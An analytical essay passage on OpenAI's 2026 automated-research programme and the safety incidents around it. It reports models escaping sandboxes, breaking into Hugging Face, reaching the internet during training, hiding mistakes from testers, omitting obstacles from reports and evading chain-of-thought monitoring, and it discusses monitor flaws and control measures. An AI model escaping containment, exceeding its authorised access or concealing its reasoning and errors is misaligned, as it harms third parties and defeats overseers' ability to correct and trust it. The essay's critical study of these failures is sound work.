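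OpenAI was franker about the difficulty than it had been in 2023. It wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, full recursive self-improvement. It could not assume that safety work would keep pace, it said, and more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It also said that having reasons to automate research did not mean rapid self-improvement should be pursued. Earlier, in *AI progress and recommendations*, it had written that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and had asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached self-improvement.

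### Why Pachocki wants the researcher

Pachocki's essay argues more fully for automating research, partly on competitive grounds. He expects AI to play a growing part in its own development, and wrote that OpenAI focuses on this because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He made the same argument about computing power, which OpenAI had sought in large amounts from around 2017 so that it could influence how AGI turned out.

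The rest of Pachocki's argument concerns alignment, which he divides into goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what someone asked, and value alignment, whether it acts on good principles when the request is unclear, conflicting or unfamiliar. For example, a goal-aligned agent asked to reduce a company's storage bill looks for savings. If the biggest saving would come from deleting the only payroll backup, and nobody has mentioned backups, the company is relying on the agent's values to keep it.

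The hard part is generalization, as it was for Leike. Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well, and a weakness in each:

- Developers can reward good behaviour while a model learns to complete tasks. Usually another AI does the scoring, against a written set of principles. This works well in typical cases but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they still observed a limit on manipulating people while ignoring other limits on their task.
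- Developers can instead build on what the model absorbed from its original training text, by adding examples of good conduct or steering it towards the better-behaved parts of what it has read. The effect may not survive later training. A model under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives can learn to bend its principles until they permit whatever achieves them.

Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of generalization and that people probably won't develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". This is his best reason for an automated researcher, since a theory of generalization is the sort of thing he would want it to find.

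It also creates a problem, because OpenAI would be asking the automated researcher for the theory that OpenAI needs to predict how the researcher will behave in new situations. Until it has that theory, OpenAI would have to rely on tests and monitoring, and Pachocki thinks its main method of monitoring is becoming less reliable.

In 2023, Leike answered a similar charge of circularity by saying that each AI would only have to help align the next one. Pachocki also hopes to proceed in stages. He wants automated research to produce new insights and theories, and to help build up safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. He also says, as the 2023 announcement did not, that confidence in safety has to limit how fast companies scale up. He wants governments to make such limits mandatory, and outside auditors, agencies or international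 bodies to enforce them.

He also argues from history that progress on alignment has come along with progress in AI generally. His examples are RLHF and reading a model's written reasoning, which became possible only with reasoning models. Both are good examples, but they came from work on models the company was going to sell, so they are the successes one would expect it to remember. They don't show that a problem with no commercial use would get solved in the same way.

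Two of Pachocki's claims are in some tension. He says the current path leads to AI that improves itself, but he also says OpenAI chooses its direction. For instance, OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but it prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research because it considers them more urgent. If every leading company automates research to stay at the frontier, those companies are partly responsible for that path.

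Pachocki wrote that greatly accelerating deep learning research was not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively, and he favours combining safer automation with coordinated slowdowns. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". His argument for building the automated researcher is therefore much weaker if nobody else agrees to slow down, because OpenAI would then have to use it under the time pressure he warns about.

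### Counting agent-workdays

OpenAI's clearest evidence for its automated research intern is how much its researchers use agents. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one that people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If someone sets three agents on the same bug for eight hours and none of them fixes it, that counts as three agent-workdays. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents were doing three times as much research as people.

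OpenAI published an update on 18 November, adding *The jagged frontier* to the title of its *Research acceleration* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that by October, agent time had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. Agents also run at weekends, so this would be about eight agent-workdays for each human workday in a five-day week, if both reports counted researchers in the same way.

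The median researcher's daily use, priced at what an outside customer would have paid, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

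Researchers find the agents valuable. When OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. The trade was hypothetical, so the exact numbers don't mean much. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024.

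### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are better evidence than running time. In November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

This is a big improvement in seven months, but agents working alone still fell short on nearly two-thirds of tasks that would take a person between half a day and a day. OpenAI had already claimed in September to have built its intern, under a definition that included tasks of a few days. People must have been helping with many of the longer tasks, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report had involved at least one human intervention.

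Agents were also much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the software that runs finished models. They succeeded 29 percent of the time at building environments for training and testing models, according to the iXBT article. Alignment researchers need many such environments because a test for deception, for example, requires a situation in which a model could plausibly get away with it.

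TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports agents' success rates on broader groups of tasks between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure.

These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers decide what to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving code tasks, and never improve. If a quarter of their tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, they succeed 38.5 percent of the time. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring tasks to half, the success rate rises to 52 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that changes in delegation might explain part of the gain. Such changes could also lower the success rate, since people may give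 better agents harder tasks, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

OpenAI's method adds more uncertainty. In September it used an AI system to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent. The time a person would have taken was also an estimate. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them.

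### Faster work and faster progress

More experiments and code don't necessarily speed up progress. OpenAI reported in September that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since records began in January 2025. But it had also acquired much more compute, which would allow more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's time and become the main bottlenecks.

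This was Leike's reason for wanting to automate at least 99 percent of the work, and the September report suggests that high-level planning is the part left. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. In January most of the output was code. By August agents were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring many runs, and one support team had stopped holding office hours because so few people came. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

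OpenAI also tracked research results with an index that combines many tests of AI capability. Its version had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. TechRadar noted that the two use different tests, so the comparison is rough. The difference is still small next to an elevenfold rise in agent time. The agents' work may take a while to show up in new models, or much of it may not matter very much.

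The November report also covered who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some of the pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

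Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring, the areas closest to alignment, told OpenAI that people had come up with every idea they named for both models. AI was helping to carry out people's ideas. This is the most relevant finding here for the 2023 plan, which depended on AI inventing better ways to align its successors.

Staff complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that needed close review, Infobae reported. One pretraining researcher still felt better than the agents at telling which ideas were worth trying, but had no confidence that this would last.

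The complaints about quality bear on two assumptions behind the 2023 plan. Agents were good at monitoring runs and troubleshooting but still struggled with planning experiments and research judgment, so skill at routine engineering evidently doesn't bring research skill with it. Leike's assumption that research is easier to judge than to produce has more support, because staff could tell that some of the work was poor. But TechRadar reported that finished-looking work could contain mistakes that needed substantial correction. These reviewers were also judging the kind of work they could do themselves, which won't be true when an AI proposes a way to align a system more capable than any that exists.

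### More people working on safety

The share of human effort spent on safety is easier to compare with OpenAI's earlier promises. OpenAI reported that documented workweeks on "Safety and Alignment" rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came from new staff and from existing researchers who switched to the area. Growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident.

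That is a real commitment of people, and it answers some of the criticism OpenAI received when its safety researchers left in 2024. But counting workweeks doesn't show whether the research is succeeding. A company whose agents had just attacked someone else's computers would need a lot more safety work even if its alignment research were making no progress. The category presumably includes urgent repairs as well as long-term research, and the percentage doesn't show how many people worked on either.

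Counting workweeks also leaves out compute, which Leike's team had lacked. An alignment researcher with one agent and an old graphics card records the same workweek as one with sixteen agents and a large share of a data centre. If agents come to do much more of the research, human workweeks will become a steadily worse measure of how seriously OpenAI takes alignment.

### What outsiders found

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied research at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. These figures come from Infobae, which took them from The Defiant. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a slightly wider range of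 about 1.3 to 3, and says Anthropic had some of the findings about risk and the analysis of bottlenecks removed from the public version of the study.

This is the best evidence from outside OpenAI that AI can speed up AI research by a lot, as the 2023 plan assumed it would, but it concerns capabilities, not alignment. At 1.9 times the old pace, two years of progress takes a little under 13 months. If alignment research hasn't sped up as much, Anthropic has less time to solve the same problems than it would have had without the agents.

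People still appear to supervise AI research closely at Anthropic, according to the company's own figures. Anthropic said its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

### How long until a full researcher?

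People who have looked at this evidence disagree about how close a fully automated researcher is. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of the METR result puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that new obstacles could appear.

The technology writer Ramez Naam comes close to the opposite conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that popular forecasts rely on tests that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He found that the length of task that agents inside OpenAI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

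Naam and Mowshowitz could both be partly right. An agent can save its users a lot of time without finishing a month-long project alone, so research could speed up while full automation is still some way off. The disagreement matters for alignment because the 2023 plan depended on a period in which AI was good enough to help but not yet too dangerous to use. That period could last for years if Naam is right, but on Mowshowitz's view it has already begun and may soon end.

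Naam's point about tests also applies to alignment research, where it is much less reassuring. Pachocki wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Experiments to make a model more capable usually produce a score, unlike arguments that an alignment method will still work on a much smarter model. An automated researcher could therefore become excellent at those experiments well before it was any use at making such arguments.

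### A stronger researcher, and people to check it

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's Preparedness Framework. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

That fault is especially troublesome in a research assistant. Suppose an agent tests a new oversight method on five models, and the method fails on one because of a problem the agent noticed. If its report covers only the four successes, a human reviewer may approve a method that needs more work. This can happen even if the agent has no hostile aim. Leike's argument that research is easy to judge depended on the reviewer having the relevant facts, or an AI critic that could find them.

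Mowshowitz thought the similar scores were a bad sign. He expected alignment to become harder and tests more misleading as models improved, so a model that only matched its predecessor's scores was probably losing ground.

OpenAI arranged for more outside checking than it had in 2023, when Leike said he wanted independent auditors for his team's work. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what each assessment needs, the four organisations can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

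Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Much of this resembles the validation step of the Superalignment plan, with outsiders doing part of the work.

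Under the agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz approved of the four organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

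OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards, so they may not test its figures on how much research AI agents can do. They could still provide the first substantial outside evidence on whether OpenAI's models are trustworthy enough to do alignment research, which counts of agent-workdays don't measure.

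## What the incidents of 2026 did to the idea of learning from release

OpenAI had argued since 2022 that some failures appear only once the public uses a model. In 2026 its most serious known failures came before release, while the company was training models, testing them or letting its own staff use them. The worst was an intrusion, and OpenAI learned that its models were behind it only after another company had detected it and made it public.

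### Two disclosures in July

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model that it had built to work alone for long periods. Two months earlier the company had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. OpenAI wrote that this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that in one case the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on the public site GitHub.

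OpenAI found these failures during a small, monitored rollout to its staff. The company halted access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to stay aligned over longer tasks, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It also rebuilt parts of its monitoring before letting staff use the model again with restrictions. This is iterative deployment with employees in place of the public, and OpenAI described it in those terms, writing that lessons from deployment could improve its tests and safeguards "before access expands".

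The next day OpenAI disclosed a worse incident, in which its own models had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had announced the week before that it had detected and contained an AI agent inside its systems, and OpenAI investigated and found its models responsible. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* recounts that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of cyberattack skills, with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment and into a Hugging Face database that held answers to the test.

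Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue". She pointed out that OpenAI had set them the task and given them the access, and she blamed a faulty reward. That is a fair explanation of why the models did it, but it is still a failure of alignment, because OpenAI did not intend them to steal from another company to get a better score. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the long-running model when he called getting round restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all".

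The public never had access to the versions involved in either incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer it was as if a new airplane had crashed during a test flight and landed on people who weren't passengers. OpenAI's customers choose to use its products, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in this test.

### What the Preparedness Framework covered

OpenAI already had a policy on when to hold a model back, the Preparedness Framework. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said that frontier models posed "increasingly severe risks" and that it was developing such a policy. It published the first version that December, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

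The version in force when the July incidents happened dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability:

- **High** means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model.
- **Critical** means a model could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must then also have safeguards while it is developing the model, even if it never plans to release it.

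For example, a model that lets an ordinary criminal gang carry out many more of its usual attacks might be rated High, while one that could break into well-defended systems without human help, using new methods, might be rated Critical.

The levels apply to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose areas where the harm could be severe and either immediate or irreversible. Learning from release works worst in these cases, so it made sense to pair it with the framework. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

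The July incidents exposed two gaps in OpenAI's framework. Its rule for High capability required safeguards before a model was released to the public, but not before it was used inside the company. The framework also mainly measured models' abilities, while the problem in July was how the models used those abilities. OpenAI had foreseen this general kind of failure and listed "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards" as research subjects, but it had not yet set thresholds for them.

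In August the company said it would rewrite the framework. It acknowledged that its existing safety assumptions had not been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

### The August pause and where the compute went

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company held back its largest planned run for longer. Besides the Hugging Face incident, it had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

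Work on Astra now had to happen in more secure computing environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many projects stopped until OpenAI could move them, and that the company moved safety and alignment work first. That order matters because pausing work on a dangerous model also stops the research that might make it safer.

Figures attributed to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* post suggest that most of the computing power taken from Astra-class models went to other models. In one week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

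Those percentages are consistent only if the other models started the week with nearly three times as much compute as the Astra-class models. Suppose the Astra-class models had 100 units and the rest had 293. During the pause, the Astra-class models lose 59 units and the others gain 50, so the total falls from 393 to 384, or by about 2 percent.

The figures don't show how much of the extra compute went to safety research. They do suggest that stopping one kind of work won't automatically free compute for alignment, because a company with many researchers always has other uses for it. To reserve compute for safety, OpenAI would need a rule protecting it from those other uses and a published count of what safety researchers had received, neither of which the 2023 pledge included.

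The speed of the shift is mildly encouraging, since OpenAI could evidently move a lot of compute to alignment within a week if it decided to. But a share of the chips would not be enough by itself. If only a few secure machines can run Astra, and other projects are using them all, alignment researchers could have a fifth of OpenAI's chips and still be limited to studying last year's models.

### Releasing one Astra and shelving the next

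OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and on 1 September classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began giving Astra to selected organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers to follow. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

This was a staged release, like GPT-2's, but OpenAI varied who could use the model and for what, rather than the model's size as it had in 2019. The release also showed that the framework allows OpenAI to sell a Critical model if OpenAI itself judges the safeguards sufficient. Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that progress in alignment might not stay far enough ahead of progress in intelligence.

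Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved the model and later cited it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) as an example of holding a model back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

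This is the best evidence that OpenAI's policy could stop a release. The company gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved, whereas the framework would have looked mainly at how capable it was. But the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same day it published this account, and its description of the decision includes no score or test result that outsiders could use to predict the next decision.

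### The September escape

On 20 September another model got onto the internet during training. Its task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the model found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. The first useful reply was "The capital of France is Paris", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model then sent 18 more questions, most of which contained clues from its task.

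No one was hurt, but OpenAI's safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would catch any successful attempt, and monitoring did catch this one. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to, and about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

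OpenAI abandoned that model, even though its training had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The model's doing the wrong thing despite that penalty is more worrying than the gap in the network, because engineers can close a gap once they know about it.

The company also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

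During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few connections OpenAI had kept open for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that one flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, so the search also benefited other companies. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no internet access.

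OpenAI said the agents had not found an easy way to get online that would also have hidden their activity from its monitoring. This does not rule out other routes. A capable model might manage a difficult one, or an easy one that triggers an alert staff are slow to act on.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. That is much faster than the two and a half hours it took in September. But a faster switch won't help when people don't know whether to stop a run, which caused at least some of the September delay.

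### Why a model's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's main way of noticing such behaviour was chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards only the result, the model gains nothing by leaving a bad plan out of its reasoning. For example, a coding agent that can't get its program to pass a test may write that it will change the test instead, and a second model monitoring that reasoning can alert someone. A person looking at the finished program might see only that it passed.

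Monitoring models' chains of thought gave OpenAI a way to notice failures that users would miss. Learning from release had been weak at catching such failures since ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) said this monitoring may be "one of few tools" for overseeing superhuman models. It also reported that when researchers penalised a model for bad thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intentions.

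OpenAI therefore tried not to train the reasoning itself. Pachocki says this was the main reason for hiding the reasoning of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, from users in 2024. If customers could read it, the company would have come under pressure to make it presentable. (OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training on it.)

Researchers elsewhere agreed that the method was valuable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called it a "unique opportunity" but said it would miss some misbehaviour. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs.

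By September 2026 Pachocki thought OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
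- Newer models can do much more without writing any reasoning down, and a monitor can't read what a model never wrote.

OpenAI may be able to reduce the mixing by designing its training differently. The growth in unwritten reasoning looks much harder to prevent, because it comes from the same basic training that makes each model more capable.

There were already signs of concealment. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes from testers. OpenAI caught these instances, so its monitoring was still useful, but we can't tell from them how many others it missed.

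Pachocki hoped to combine written reasoning with signals from inside the network. OpenAI's expanded monitoring does some of this. Probes scan the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can review the whole record before deciding whether to alert a person.

Monitoring software can also have ordinary bugs. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have exploited to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

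### Safety cases and outside assessors

On 28 September, eight days after the escape, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper says these should ideally be full safety cases, like those in aviation.

The September incident illustrates why it helps to write the argument down. OpenAI could identify which assumption had failed and which had held, and the failure gave it a definite reason to stop other runs that relied on the same assumption. Without the document, staff might have argued over whether a trivial exchange about Paris mattered.

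The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend that automated graders never see a model's reasoning, that developers track how often models recognise a test and set limits that would block further training, and that records of what agents did be impossible to alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use. They would therefore not cover the long-running model's failures during its staff rollout.

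OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that earlier evidence doesn't cover. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also notice that it is being tested. *How we measure alignment*, a later OpenAI post, reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. In this case the tests overstated how often the models ignored warnings, but the gap means that a test score can be a poor estimate of how often a model will misbehave.

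Outside assessors could check whether such arguments are sound. OpenAI signed up four organisations on 16 November, each with a different job. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Like Mowshowitz, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the terms. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessment had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships,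 and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Von Arx has the stronger argument. Some of the most useful information in September was that staff had not known whether the run should stop. An assessor might never discover that from the source code and training data, but would probably hear about it in casual conversation with staff.

### Safety reviews before release, and a lawsuit

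OpenAI's 18 November account divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how well aligned the model is. As the model gets wider access, the company has to rely more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system.

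In its 2022 case for release, OpenAI mostly described what it learned after customers got a model. It now treats internal use as a deployment with its own dangers, and it says its requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was much harsher. In a lawsuit the state filed against OpenAI in November, he described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. OpenAI said publicly that month that it was pacing development and holding models back when necessary.

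The figure of 80 is an allegation, and an incident can be anything from a misplaced file to a break-in. But OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so Hugging Face was not an isolated case. The pauses are evidence against the claim about culture, but most of them came after the July incidents, so they are weaker evidence of how OpenAI weighed safety against speed when it set up the test that went wrong.

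### Whether the failures taught OpenAI in time

OpenAI has a decent case that iteration worked. In July, only another company's disclosure revealed that OpenAI's agents had escaped, while in September OpenAI's own monitors raised the alarm in 15 minutes and the damage was negligible. The company also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

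The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert. OpenAI had built the new system after studying the replayed incident, so the system would be expected to pass that test, whereas the incident it caught in September was new.

The first argument that iteration failed is that the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any release could have taught OpenAI to prevent it. Releasing GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards would have given the company little evidence of what the model would do with its refusals reduced and a difficult test to pass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the general point that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

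Mowshowitz wrote in July that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching each new symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". The long-running model, the Hugging Face agents and the September agent all got past restrictions to finish a task. The September agent, a model in training, did so even after the first two failures and weeks of repairs. OpenAI had become much better at detecting and containing the behaviour, but there is far less evidence that it had removed the cause.

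Iteration worked in 2026, but mostly for improving security, and the lessons came from inside the company. Learning this way is enough while failures are survivable and someone notices them, but it is a poor basis for handling a model at the Critical level, where the first bad failure could be irreversible.

Internal use can't fully replace public release either. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its staff's work is unusual and that findings from it may not apply elsewhere. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. An OpenAI engineer may notice a mistake like that quickly, but a small business might have nobody watching the alerts.
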